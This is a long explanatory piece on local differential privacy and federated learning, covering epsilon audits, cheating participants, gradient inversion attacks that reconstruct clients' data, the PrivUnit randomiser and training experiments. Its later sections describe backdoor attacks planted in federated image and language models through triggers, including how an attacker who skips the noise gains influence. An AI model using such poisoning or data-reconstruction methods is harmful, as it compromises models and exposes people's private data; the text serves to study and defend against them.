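For randomised response with a stated ε of 1, the best rule is to believe the report, which gives T = 0.731 and F = 0.269 in the long run. With 10,000 runs on each input, an auditor who allows for chance in both rates can show that ε is at least about 0.96. Large values are harder to confirm. Even if the rule made no false guesses in 10,000 runs, its long-run rate of false guesses could be about 0.04%, so the audit could not show an ε above about 8.

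The choice of rule matters more for longer reports. In the optimised row of digits at ε = 1, a rule that looks only at the digit for x gives a bound of ln(0.5/0.269), or 0.62. Also requiring the digit for x′ to be 0 raises the bound to the full 1. An audit that checks both digits would also catch a common mistake. If a programmer reversed every digit with probability 1/(e + 1), believing this gave ε = 1 for the whole row, the audit would return a value close to 2.

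Brogan describes in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* how researchers at Imperial College London showed that Apple's use of the local model could expose a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings. Apple's ε covers each emoji separately, but a person's skin tone preference influences many of the emoji they type. An audit of single reports can miss this, so an auditor has to attack a long series of reports from the same person.

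### Participants who lie

The local definition also protects people who cheat. Every report has to be possible for every true value, so no single report can prove that a phone ignored the randomiser, and the collector's correction for noise magnifies the damage. In the formula that Ding and colleagues use, each "yes" adds e^ε/(e^ε − 1) to the count and each "no" subtracts 1/(e^ε − 1). Changing one report from "no" to "yes" therefore moves the count by

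(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With randomised response, one false report moves the estimated count by about 1.04 at ε = 4, 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1, compared with 1 when a trusted collector holds the data.

Suppose the true count is 8,000, and somebody makes 1,000 of the phone maker's million phones report epilepsy. The estimate rises by about 1,600 at ε = 1 and by about 10,500 at ε = 0.1. The noise also grows as ε falls, so for any small ε it takes about √n dishonest phones out of n to shift the count by as much as the noise does. Adding users reduces the noise as a share of the total, but it does not reduce the error from dishonest phones if the same fraction of new users is dishonest. If 1% of phones cheat at ε = 0.1, the estimated share is about 10 points too high, whether there are a million users or a billion.

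Dishonest phones can distort the results more when a question has many categories. With k-ary response, 1,024 categories and ε = 1, a single report adds about 596 to the count of the category it names, so a hundred dishonest phones could add about 60,000 to one category. In the optimised row of digits, each false 1 adds only about 3. But an honest row has a 1 in about 276 places, so a dishonest phone can raise 276 categories of its choice and still send a row that looks normal. With hashing, it can search for a function that puts the categories it is meant to raise into the same group.

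The collector can limit this freedom by choosing the hash function itself. It can also look for groups of phones whose reports are too consistent with one another to be random, although a careful attacker can add some noise to hide the pattern. A stronger defence uses cryptography: the phone and the collector generate the random numbers together, and the phone proves that it used them without revealing its true answer. A dishonest phone can then lie only about its true value, and each lie moves the count by 1 on average, as it would with a trusted collector.

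None of these measures stops one person from posing as thousands. To prevent this, the collector has to check that each report comes from a different real device, but Apple, for example, deliberately removes the identifiers that would make this easy. In federated learning, an attacker who controls a phone can go beyond distorting a count and try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the trained model shows only for certain inputs.

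## 2016 to 2018: federated learning and the server that sees every update

Google, Apple and Microsoft collected a small report from each device, such as one randomised emoji. In federated learning, which researchers at Google introduced in 2016, each *client* (a participating phone or organisation) returns much more data, in an update with one number for every parameter (adjustable number) in the model. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) describes a common belief that updates held less information than the data, and that averaging over many examples made the original data impossible to recover. Experiments in that paper and others contradicted this belief.

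### How an update can contain the data

Suppose the phone maker trains a model to predict epilepsy from three facts: a person's age, how often they saw a doctor last year, and whether they take a certain drug. The model multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. Statisticians call this a generalised linear model. To train it, a phone calculates the *gradient*, a list showing how the model's error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Bhowmick and colleagues point out that for one example x, the gradient of any such model is

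c · x

where c is a single number. In this model, c is the predicted probability minus the true answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

Suppose a 40-year-old with epilepsy saw a doctor three times and takes the drug, and the model gave them a 30% chance of having epilepsy. Then c is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, and the phone sends −28, −2.1 and −0.7 for the three weights. The gradient for the bias is c, so the phone also sends −0.7 for the bias. The server divides the three weight gradients by the bias gradient and gets 40, 3 and 1. It also learns the diagnosis, because c is negative only when the true answer is "yes".

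Geiping and colleagues proved that the same kind of division recovers the exact input to a network made of many *fully connected* layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values from the layer before. The proof covers one example at a time and requires only that the error depends on at least one unit in each layer.

For other kinds of network, the server can guess the data and correct the guess. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) began with an image of random noise and a random label. They adjusted both, up to 1,200 times, to bring the gradient they produced closer to the real one. They tested this on ResNet-56, an image network, with random weights and some changes that made its calculations smoother. On four image datasets, the mean square error of the recovered pixels was below 0.03, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The best earlier method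 had errors above 0.2. They also recovered three sentences almost word for word from the gradients of a language model.

Geiping and colleagues considered those settings contrived, since real networks are deeper and do not keep random weights. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, and recovered recognisable photographs from the gradients of a trained network with 152 layers. The results varied a lot. Two pictures of fish came out clearly, while the reconstruction of a black swan revealed almost nothing. When a client averaged the gradients of 100 images, the server could still recover several of the images.

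### A 2026 attack on whole batches

A gradient averaged over a batch mixes many people's data, or many of one person's photos, which should make it harder for the server to recover individual examples. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) found a way to separate the examples when the network's first layer is fully connected and its units output zero when their total input is negative.

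1. The server looks for a unit that only one image in the batch switched on. That unit's gradient is a multiple of the image, so dividing by its bias gradient gives the image exactly.
2. The server runs the image through its own copy of the model with every possible label. Only the true label reproduces the gradient it received. If no label does, the candidate was a mixture of images and the server discards it.
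3. The server subtracts the image's share from the total gradient. Some units that two images had switched on now have only one left, and the server returns to step 1.

The test used a two-layer network with 1,000 units in the first layer, random weights and a single round of training. The server followed the rules and only looked at the update it received. The table shows the share of each batch that the server recovered exactly.

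| Examples in the batch | Photographs (ImageNet) | Phone motion-sensor data | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.7% | 100% | 48.4% |
| 128 | 94.7% | 47.5% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 17.5% | 11.5% | 0.2% |

Changing the biases before sending out the model raised the server's success rate from 12% to 98% with 300 photographs in a batch. Unusual examples are the easiest to recover because they switch on units that the others do not, so people with unusual data are most at risk. In one batch of 256 photographs, the server recovered 61 before it ran out of isolated images, and the first it recovered were darker and less typical than the rest.

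These attacks have not worked against every kind of network. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's tests, the client sent the gradient of a single batch, but in practice clients often take several training steps before sending an update. Few image networks start with a fully connected layer. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested the guess-and-correct method on modern image classifiers and object detectors. They concluded that a server that follows the rules is unlikely to rebuild a photograph from a realistic system, even when the update comes from a single photograph. That conclusion does not cover servers that alter the model, attacks that solve for the data exactly, or attackers who already have a good model of what the clients' data looks like. It also covers only images, and fully connected first layers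 suit tables of numbers such as medical records or sensor readings.

A company could choose a network that resists every published attack, but it would be relying on nobody finding a better attack. Before 2026, attackers who could alter the model recovered about half of a batch of 100 in one round. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovered nearly all of a batch of 128 photographs without altering the model. The guarantee of local differential privacy does not depend on which attack the server uses or how the network is built.

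### Who sees what

Most federated systems that use differential privacy add the noise on the server. Three kinds of observer then see different things:

| Observer | No noise | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A curious server | Every client's exact update | Every client's exact update | Only randomised updates |
| A hacker who copies the server's files | Any exact updates it has kept | Any exact updates it has kept | Only randomised updates |
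| Someone who has the finished model | A model that may have memorised data | A model that the central ε covers | A model that the local ε covers, usually with a much smaller central ε |

The row for the curious server gives the main argument for local differential privacy. Central noise limits what anyone can learn from the average, but the server holds every exact update in memory before adding the noise. Choosing a smaller central ε adds more noise but protects people only from those who see the result. If people distrust the server, the noise has to be added before their updates reach it.

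Users can't check a company's promise to delete each update as soon as it finishes averaging it. Deletion would leave a hacker little to steal, but a hacker who stays on the server can copy updates as they arrive. A later section covers the alternatives, which are to hide individual updates from the server with encryption or to process them in protected hardware.

Bhowmick and colleagues at Apple proposed combining local and central differential privacy. Each phone randomises its update with a large ε, which limits what curious employees can reconstruct. The server then shrinks any update that is too long and adds more noise, which gives a much smaller ε against outsiders who study the finished model. The smaller ε depends on the server doing this correctly, while the phone's guarantee holds regardless.

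### Whether an update is personal data

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous data, so operators have a strong reason to want their updates to count as anonymous. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Federated Learning* (2025), written with Spain's data protection agency, warns operators not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. It advises them to check, before each system starts, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the clients send. If so, operators need safeguards and should tell people about the risk.

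The EDPS considered the risk lower than that of sharing the raw data. It wrote that reconstruction is complicated, works for only a fraction of the data and may be impossible in most cases. The 2026 attack makes that less reassuring for small batches and vulnerable types of network. The EDPS recommends safeguards including differential privacy, encryption and protected hardware, but does not say whether the noise should be local or central, or how small ε should be. The paper describes the technology and is not an official EDPS policy position.

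In *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit asks organisations to consider attackers who see gradients, follow the model over time, obtain a single client's update or manipulate the model. Local noise limits what each of these attackers learns about a client.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The project was not extended after the country's privacy authority found that the model weights each provider sent might contain sensitive information that the other could extract. The authority had no figure for how much the weights could reveal. An ε would have provided one, but someone would still have had to decide whether it was small enough.

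### A locally private training round

With local noise, a round of training has six steps:

1. **Receive.** The server chooses some clients and sends them the current model.
2. **Compute.** Each client trains the model on its own data and subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, which gives its update.
3. **Clip.** The client calculates the update's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this exceeds a fixed maximum C, the client shrinks every entry in proportion until the length is C.
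4. **Randomise.** The client applies a randomiser to the clipped update.
5. **Send.** The client sends only the randomised update.
6. **Average.** The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

Clipping is needed because the randomiser has to hide the difference between any two possible updates, and without a limit that difference could be arbitrarily large. An update of (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it to C = 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). The clipped update keeps its direction but loses its original length, so clients with unusually large updates have less influence on the average.

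The most common randomiser adds an independent Gaussian random number to each entry. Two clipped updates can point in opposite directions, so they may be up to 2C apart. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give the classic formula for the standard deviation, which is valid when ε is below 1:

σ = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 19.4. Every entry of the update gets noise with this standard deviation, however many entries there are.

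### PrivUnit

Bhowmick and colleagues designed a randomiser called PrivUnit for updates with many values. It handles an update's direction separately from its magnitude. The direction is a point on a sphere in a space with one dimension for each model parameter.

In the simplest version, the client divides the sphere into two halves, one of them centred on the true direction. With probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) it picks a random point from that half, and otherwise from the opposite half. A given point is p/(1 − p) = e^ε times as likely to come from a client whose true direction is within 90 degrees of it as from one whose direction is farther away. This is Warner's randomised response, with the two halves of the sphere in place of yes and no.

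The full version replaces the near half with a smaller cap around the true direction. If the cap covers a share s of the sphere, the guarantee becomes

ε = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln((1 − s)/s)

A smaller cap gives a more accurate direction but uses more of the privacy budget. At ε = 8 in a million dimensions, the best cap covers about 0.3% of the sphere, and the client samples from it about 90% of the time.

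The point the client picks is only slightly aligned with the true direction, because in a million dimensions nearly every point on the sphere is almost at right angles to any given direction. The client multiplies the point by a correction factor before sending it, so that the reports average out to the true direction. At ε = 0.5 this factor is about 5,100, so the client sends a vector 5,100 units long instead of 1 unit long.

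If the length of the update also matters, the client reports it with a separate randomiser, ScalarDP. It randomly rounds the length to one of several evenly spaced levels, so that the rounded value is right on average, and then applies k-ary randomised response to the level. The total ε is the sum of the ε for the length and the ε for the direction. Bhowmick and colleagues proved that PrivUnit's error is within a constant factor of the best possible for any ε up to roughly the number of parameters, while the earlier method by Duchi and colleagues was optimal only for ε up to about 1.

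### A model with a million parameters

Suppose 1,000 clients each send one update with a million entries, clipped to length 1, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The signal is the average of the true updates, which has length at most 1.

Each client adds local Gaussian noise with σ = 19.4 to each of a million entries, so the length of its noise vector is about 19.4 · √1,000,000 = 19,400. Independent noise partly cancels, so averaging over 1,000 clients divides this length by √1,000, leaving about 613. The noise in the average is at least 613 times as long as the signal.

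A trusted server can provide the same ε and δ by adding noise once to the sum of the updates. Changing one client's update moves the sum by at most 2, so σ is again 19.4 and the noise again has length 19,400. The server then divides the noisy sum by 1,000, which reduces the noise to a length of about 19. That is still longer than the signal, but 32 times shorter than the noise left after averaging in the local model.

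More clients reduce the noise in both cases. Reducing it to length 1 takes about 19,400 clients with a trusted server and the square of that, about 376 million, with local noise.

The noise obscures the update less than its length suggests, because it is spread over a million directions, and its typical size along any one of them in the local average is only about 0.6. If the clients' updates are mostly similar, the average still points slightly towards the true update. But the true direction is unknown, so adding the whole average to the model would move it mostly at random. The server therefore has to take many tiny steps.

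Better methods reduce the numbers considerably. Balle and Wang showed that the classic formula adds more noise than necessary and replaced it with an exact calculation, which here reduces σ from 19.4 to 14.1. Their method also works for larger ε. The table gives the number of clients each method needs to reduce the noise to length 1. PrivUnit has δ = 0. Its figures are for updates that all have length exactly 1, so none of the privacy budget is used to report the length.

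| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Central Gaussian noise, exact | 14,100 clients | 1,200 clients |
| Local Gaussian noise, exact | 198 million | 1.4 million |
| Local PrivUnit | 26 million | 133,000 |

PrivUnit needs far fewer clients than local Gaussian noise, and at a larger ε a large phone maker could have enough clients. The number of clients needed under local privacy also grows in proportion to the number of parameters, consistent with the limits that Duchi and colleagues proved in 2013. By the classic formula, a model with only 1,000 parameters would need 376,000 clients at ε = 0.5. These figures concern only the accuracy of one average, and a later section covers how well models trained this way perform.

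The table shows why companies that use the local form for training choose values of ε that would be alarming for a survey question. Bhowmick and colleagues defend such values by assuming that the observer knows little beforehand, since ε limits how much a report can change the observer's belief. If a curious employee has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the content of a photograph, a report at ε = 8 can raise that chance to at most about one in 335,000. The argument is sound for photographs, which can vary in a vast number of ways, but not for a yes-or-no fact, which the employee could guess correctly half the time without the report.

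### How training spends the budget

Most models take more than one round to train, and a client uses more of its privacy budget in every round it joins. Chrome avoided this by storing one noisy answer and reusing it, but a client in federated learning cannot, because its update changes as the model changes between rounds.

Simple addition gives a total ε of 50 for a client that joins 100 rounds at ε = 0.5. Gaussian noise allows a much better calculation. Balle and Wang use the fact that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a Gaussian report is normally distributed, with mean D²/(2σ²) and variance D²/σ², where D is the distance between the two possible updates. The means and variances add up over several rounds, so T reports with noise σ reveal as much as one report with noise σ/√T. With the exact σ of 14.1, 100 rounds give a total ε of about 6.6, with δ still at 0.00001.

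Under the same rule, a client that keeps its total at ε = 0.5 over 100 rounds has to add ten times as much noise in every round. Averaging over the 100 rounds divides the noise by ten, so the server gets only the accuracy of a single round. Asking the same clients again therefore doesn't improve precision, though later rounds are still useful because the clients respond to an improved model. A server with plenty of clients does better to ask new ones each round.

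Phones go offline and hospitals join late, so one client may have sent five reports while another has sent 80. Behnia, Birrell and colleagues (2025), in *Local Differential Privacy for Federated Learning with Fixed Memory Usage and Per-Client Privacy*, argue that each client needs its own running total of privacy loss, since a single figure for the whole system overstates the loss for some clients and understates it for others. Choosing clients at random reduces the central ε against outsiders who cannot tell who took part, but it does not reduce a client's local ε, because the server knows whom it chose.

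### One record or everything a client holds

In the six steps above, the client clips its whole update, which gives a *per-client* guarantee covering everything it holds. Many systems instead give a *per-record* guarantee, which hides only whether one message, photo or patient is in the data. Researchers call both local differential privacy because the client adds the noise in both cases.

For a per-record guarantee, the client calculates a separate gradient for each record in a batch, clips each to length C, averages them and adds noise to the average. With 100 records and C = 1, replacing one record changes the average by at most 2/100, so the client needs only a hundredth of the noise. In the million-parameter case, the classic formula requires about 37,600 clients instead of 376 million.

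The client can also reduce the per-record ε by choosing the batch at random and keeping the choice secret, since the server then cannot be sure that a given record was used. The standard calculations assume that each record is included independently at random, so the batch size varies. Behnia and colleagues found that memory use could range from 7 to 21 gigabytes for a batch size of 120, which might force smaller hospitals to drop out. Their method keeps the batch size fixed but adds slightly more noise. The "per-client privacy" in their title refers to the running total kept for each client, while the guarantee covers one record.

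The number of clients is much smaller because the guarantee protects much less. Suppose all 100 records in someone's batch show that they have epilepsy, and without it their average gradient would point the opposite way. The two possible averages are 2 apart, while the noise along that direction is only 0.19. The server can tell them apart almost every time, even though the stated ε is 0.5.

The appropriate guarantee depends on who the clients are. If they are hospitals and each patient has one record, a per-record guarantee protects each patient. If each patient has many records, the hospital has to group them by patient and clip each patient's total contribution. If the clients are phones, each one usually holds a single person's data, so only the per-client guarantee covers the person.

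### What a dishonest server can still do

The local guarantee holds even if the server sends out a rigged model. Behnia and colleagues add the condition that the server has no information about the client's data or random numbers beyond what the client has already reported.

A rigged model can, however, bring the actual leak closer to the worst case that ε allows. Suppose the server designs a model whose update points one way if the phone's owner has epilepsy and the opposite way if not, and both are equally likely beforehand. With exact Gaussian noise and clipping to length 1, the server's best guess from one report is right 53% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 80% of the time at ε = 8. With PrivUnit the figures are 62% and 95%. PrivUnit produces better averages for the same ε, but its leak is also closer to the maximum. The server would usually learn much less from a model that isn't rigged,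 so privacy at a large ε depends partly on the server's good behaviour, which local differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the server averages correctly. Behnia and colleagues point out that clients add noise because they distrust the server, yet still rely on it to combine their updates honestly. The server could leave out some hospitals' updates, so that the model works badly for their patients, or add updates of its own that plant a backdoor. Publishing all the updates would expose this, but hospitals and companies rarely want to. Behnia and colleagues instead have the clients exchange encrypted copies of their updates and use them to check jointly, after each round, that the new model was computed from exactly those updates.

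## 2018 to 2026: what happened when models were trained this way

In 2018 Bhowmick and colleagues trained models to test PrivUnit, their randomiser for updates. They began with a 500-parameter model and simulated data from 100,000 people, each of whom sent one randomised gradient. The model did no better than random guessing unless ε was at least about 62, an eighth of the number of parameters. Useful image and language models have millions of parameters, so the researchers turned to values of ε in the hundreds and thousands, and argued that such values can still protect people.

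### Why a large epsilon might be enough

Their argument, outlined earlier, concerns a curious employee who starts with little idea of what is on anyone's phone, rather than an observer who only has to choose between two candidates. A large ε may be harmless if the employee's chance of reconstructing the data was tiny to begin with.

For photographs it can be extremely small. Suppose the employee wants a blurred version of a picture, which k numbers describe. A guess counts as a success if its cosine similarity to the truth is above a. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.) For values of a up to about 0.7, the chance of success after seeing the report is at most

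e^(ε + ρ) · (1 − a²)^(k/2)

Here ρ limits how much the employee already knows. It is 0 if every picture seems equally likely to the employee. Otherwise, no picture can seem more than e^ρ times as likely as it would to somebody who knew nothing.

With k = 10,000, a = 0.5 and ρ = 0, the chance starts at about e^−1,438, and a report at ε = 500 raises it to at most e^−938. Smaller targets get much less protection. With k = 100, the chance starts at about one in 1.8 million, a report at ε = 8 can raise it to one in 590, and above ε = 14.4 the formula gives no guarantee.

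The formula's weak point is ρ. Real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, and someone with a good image generator already knows much more about what a photograph looks like than the formula assumes when ρ = 0. If ρ were 1,000 in the first example, ε = 500 would give no guarantee, even though the picture has 10,000 numbers.

Text needs more care because everybody uses the same common words. Bhowmick and colleagues recommend that a phone join training only after its owner has typed many varied messages, and that ε be a small fraction of the number of different items, such as words, that go into an update.

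### Apple's image and language models

They then trained four larger models. They simulated the clients by dividing public datasets into batches and treating each batch as one client's data.

| Task | Parameters trained | Clients per round | Data per client | Local ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), from scratch | 3.3 million | 200 | 100 images | 50 to 500 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), from scratch | 1.1 million | 75 | 500 images | 100 to 5,000 |
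| Flickr photographs, last layers of a pretrained network | 1.3 million | 100 | 128 images | 50 to 5,000 |
| Next word in Reddit comments, pretrained on Wikipedia | 13.4 million | 200 | 1,000 sentences | 100 to 10,000 |

Each ε in the table covers the direction of one update, and reporting the update's length adds another 10. Accuracy came close to that of the same model trained without noise at the largest values of ε, but fell substantially at the smaller ones. The two pretrained models also had less to learn. The language model already predicted about 15.5% of words correctly before training on any Reddit comments.

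The language experiment fits poorly with the advice about text. If the items are single words, a thousand sentences contain perhaps a few thousand different words, so an ε of 2,500 or 10,000 is not a small fraction of that number.

Bhowmick and colleagues' server adds extra noise to protect against outsiders. For this noise, they give central ε values of 1.9 for the digits, 1.76 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Reddit, with δ at one in a billion. These values assume a population of ten million and larger rounds than the ones they simulated.

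### An observer with a shortlist

The settings for the digits model can be used to calculate how well an observer with more prior knowledge would do. PrivUnit's report lands in the cap around the true direction with probability p. Bhowmick and colleagues used 99% of ε to narrow the cap and 1% to raise p. At ε = 50, p is 62%, while a random point would land in the cap with probability below 1 in 10^20.

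Suppose the observer has to choose between two updates that point in clearly different directions. The observer checks whether the report lies in either cap, and tosses a coin if it lies in neither. This gives the right answer 81% of the time at ε = 50, 87% at ε = 100, 96% at ε = 250 and over 99% at ε = 500. (The earlier figure for ε = 8 was higher than the one for ε = 50 here because that version of PrivUnit spent more of ε on raising p.)

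A much longer shortlist adds little protection for the person. Even with a billion clearly different candidate updates, one of them true, an observer can identify the true one from the report at ε = 50 about 62% of the time, because the report almost never lands in a wrong candidate's cap.

Such a list would be hard to make in practice, because an update in this experiment mixes 100 images over five training steps and each candidate would have to cover the whole collection. Recovering someone's messages from an update at ε = 50 may therefore be very hard for an employee with no prior knowledge of them. But if having epilepsy changes a person's update a lot, an employee who can predict the update both with and without epilepsy needs a list of only two.

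The disagreement is therefore about which observer to plan for, and a company cannot know how much its employees already know about particular users. Bhowmick and colleagues do not apply the argument to every observer. They say a small ε is essentially the only effective protection against a powerful outsider, so their server adds its own noise.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *sqSGD*, point out that when a model has about as many parameters as there are clients, or more, a small ε can make the error in the average gradient too large for training to work. They therefore chose large values of ε and tried to improve accuracy at those values. In their method, each client picks a random subset of its gradient's entries, rounds each to one of 16 or 128 levels, and randomises the result.

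In one experiment, researchers split three datasets of small images (digits, characters and clothing) among ten clients and trained networks with about 120,000 and 1.7 million parameters. Their method was more accurate than most of its rivals at the same ε and message size. One rival did about as well on the smaller network at stricter settings, but failed on the larger one. The ε in these comparisons covers a single round, though all ten clients join every round. By simple addition, a client's total ε after 100 rounds is 100 times the stated figure.

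### Testing the noise with attacks

Known attacks may achieve much less than the worst case that ε allows. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) measured the difference by attacking models trained with local or central noise.

Naseri and colleagues use a per-record guarantee for local privacy and a per-client guarantee for central privacy, so an ε of 3 means different things in the two cases. They warn against comparing the values directly.

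The first experiments tested backdoor attacks. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the model to read any digit as a zero if its bottom-right pixel was white. This experiment had 2,400 clients with 100 images each, and in each of 300 rounds the server chose 24 clients, always including one attacker. On CIFAR-10 the attacker wanted the model to classify red cars as cats, and on Reddit to complete a sentence about London with a chosen word. On Sentiment140, a set of tweets labelled positive or negative, the attacker wanted the model to classify tweets containing "I feel great" as negative.

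| Dataset and number of clients | ε (local / central) | Backdoor success: no defence | Local | Central | Normal accuracy: no defence | Local | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, 2,400 | 3 / 3 | 88% | 10% | 6% | 92% | 62% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 2.5 / 2.8 | 90% | 10% | 8% | 84% | 67% | 78% |
| Reddit, 51,548 | 1.7 / 1.2 | 83% | 45% | 40% | 19% | 15% | 16% |
| Sentiment140, 660,120 | 1.9 / 2.2 | 95% | 20% | 15% | 80% | 58% | 55% |

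The Reddit row shows one of three trigger sentences, and the other two gave similar results. Both kinds of noise made the backdoors much less reliable, but local noise greatly reduced accuracy. On EMNIST the model misread more than a third of normal digits. Elsewhere, Naseri and colleagues give its accuracy as 69%, which is still far below 92%. The sentiment model, choosing between two answers, was right 58% of the time. Raising the local ε to 7.5 on EMNIST brought accuracy up to 82%, but the backdoor then worked 47% of the time.

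A simpler defence did as well on EMNIST. When the server capped the length of every update at 3 and added no noise, the backdoor succeeded 7% of the time and accuracy stayed at about 90%. With a cap of 5, the backdoor succeeded 37% of the time, so the cap has to be tight. Capping updates on the server does not improve privacy, because the server sees the originals, but someone who only wants to stop this backdoor has little reason to add local noise.

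The local results in the table also rely on the attacker adding noise like everybody else, but an attacker can skip this step. When only the honest clients added noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. Normal accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 76% with 30 attackers among 100 EMNIST clients.

Naseri and colleagues explain that the privacy rules restrict how honest clients can change the model, so a client that ignores the rules has more influence. In this setup, clients clip their own updates, so an attacker can send an update of any length. A server that also clips the updates it receives, as in Apple's design, would remove part of that advantage.

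### Guessing who was in the data

Next they tested privacy with an attack that predicts whether a particular record was in the training data. Random guessing is right half the time. Four clients trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

A client that tampered with its own updates to expose the others guessed right 75% of the time. Local noise at ε = 8.6 reduced this to 55%, and central noise at ε = 5.8 reduced it to 52%. A server that isolated a client and tampered with the model it received guessed right 91% of the time, and local noise reduced this to 53%. Central noise offers no protection from the server. The model's accuracy fell from 82% to 68% with local noise and to 69% with central noise.

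On hospital discharge records from Texas, local noise cut the server's success from 71% to 59%. The model's accuracy fell from 56% to 48%.

At ε = 8.6, the definition would allow an observer to be right 99.98% of the time, so this attack fell far short of the limit. That supports the view that a large ε often protects better in practice than in the worst case. This evidence is weaker than a guarantee, because a better attack could come closer to the limit, and researchers cannot test the noise they choose against attacks that nobody has invented.

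In the last attack, between 5 and 30 clients trained a model to recognise gender in photographs of faces, and the attacker tried to infer from a client's updates whether its photographs showed people of a particular race. Local noise at ε = 10.7 made no significant difference to the attacker's success. A per-record guarantee does not hide a property that many of a client's photographs share.

With so few clients, central noise hurt the model's accuracy before it stopped the attack, even though such noise covers a client's whole contribution. With ten clients and a central ε of 4.7, the model's accuracy was 57%. At ε = 8.1, accuracy was 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%.

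### Ten clients with plenty of data each

The 2025 results of Behnia and colleagues look much better than those of Naseri and colleagues. Behnia's group compared its method, which uses fixed batches and per-client totals, with two standard ways of calculating the privacy loss. With 30,000 images on each client and a batch size of 128, its method used 14 gigabytes of memory throughout, while the others needed up to 46.

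The privacy calculation is more cautious than the standard ones, so the clients had to add roughly twice as much noise for the same ε. Every experiment had ten clients. The image models used the VGG11 network. For language, the clients fine-tuned BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, for five rounds.

| Task | Accuracy at a smaller ε | Accuracy at ε = 10 | Standard methods at ε = 10 |
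|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.3% (ε = 2) | 96.4% | about 97% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 89.4% (ε = 2) | 89.7% | 89.7% to 89.9% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 82.3% (ε = 6) | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Spotting duplicate questions (QQP) | 84.8% (ε = 6) | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Matching questions with answers (QNLI) | 82.9% (ε = 2) | 85.4% | at most 86.6% |
| Film review sentiment (SST2) | 87.7% (ε = 8) | 88.4% | 89.4% to 89.7% |

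The doubled noise lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. On EMNIST, a model trained without any noise reached 89.9%, so privacy reduced accuracy very little there. The standard methods in the last column also add local noise, so for most of the tasks the comparison shows the accuracy lost to the new accounting rather than to privacy.

These ε values are totals over all rounds, and the accuracy at ε = 2 is far higher than anything Naseri and colleagues achieved at ε = 3. This is probably mainly because each client had more data. Naseri's EMNIST clients had 100 images each and trained on batches of 20, while Behnia's used batches of 1,024. At the same noise setting, the larger batch makes the noise in the average gradient about 50 times smaller. The two versions of EMNIST also contain different sets of characters, so the accuracies are not strictly comparable.

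Clients with that much data are more like hospitals than phones, but some hospital tasks may be harder. In *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026), a model trained on pooled data without noise was 78.6% accurate. With a fixed amount of local noise, accuracy was 55.2% at ε = 100, 63.4% at ε = 200 and 70.2% at ε = 500. It was still three points below the pooled model's at ε = 2,000, a value that puts practically no limit on what an informed observer could infer. Accuracy also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly nine points at ε = 200.

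### Noise layer by layer, and an epsilon below one

Some recent results combine high accuracy with a very small ε. Li, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *LaDP-FL*, start from the observation that a neural network's layers do not all matter equally, so adding the same noise to each of them wastes accuracy. Their clients proceed layer by layer:

1. The client measures the size of the layer's weights after local training. If it is below a threshold, the client sends the layer without noise.
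2. Otherwise, the client compares the layer with the same layer in the shared model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
3. The client adds Gaussian noise, with more noise the closer the two layers are. Li and colleagues reason that a layer close to the shared model is easier for an attacker to recover from it.

The experiments used 100 clients, with a random tenth taking part in each of 400 rounds. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 network reached 77.8% accuracy at ε = 0.2 and 90.1% at ε = 0.5, compared with 58.4% and 70.6% when noise was added to every layer. On CIFAR-100, a smaller network reached 15.7% and 40.4%, compared with 1.2% and 22.1% when noise was added to every layer.

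The ε of 0.5 covers only one round. Each client takes part in about 40 rounds, so simple addition gives a total of 20, which is much weaker protection than an ε of 0.5 for the whole of training. The value of δ is a bigger problem, because Li and colleagues set it at 0.02 per round when each client has about 500 images. A client that published each of its images with probability 2% in every round, and sent nothing else, would satisfy that guarantee with ε = 0. After 40 rounds it would have published, on average, more than half of them.

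The guarantee does not cover the layers without noise. Their weights depend on the client's data, and sending them exactly violates the local definition for every ε. The client also uses its private data to decide which layers get noise and how much, and that choice can reveal information about the data.

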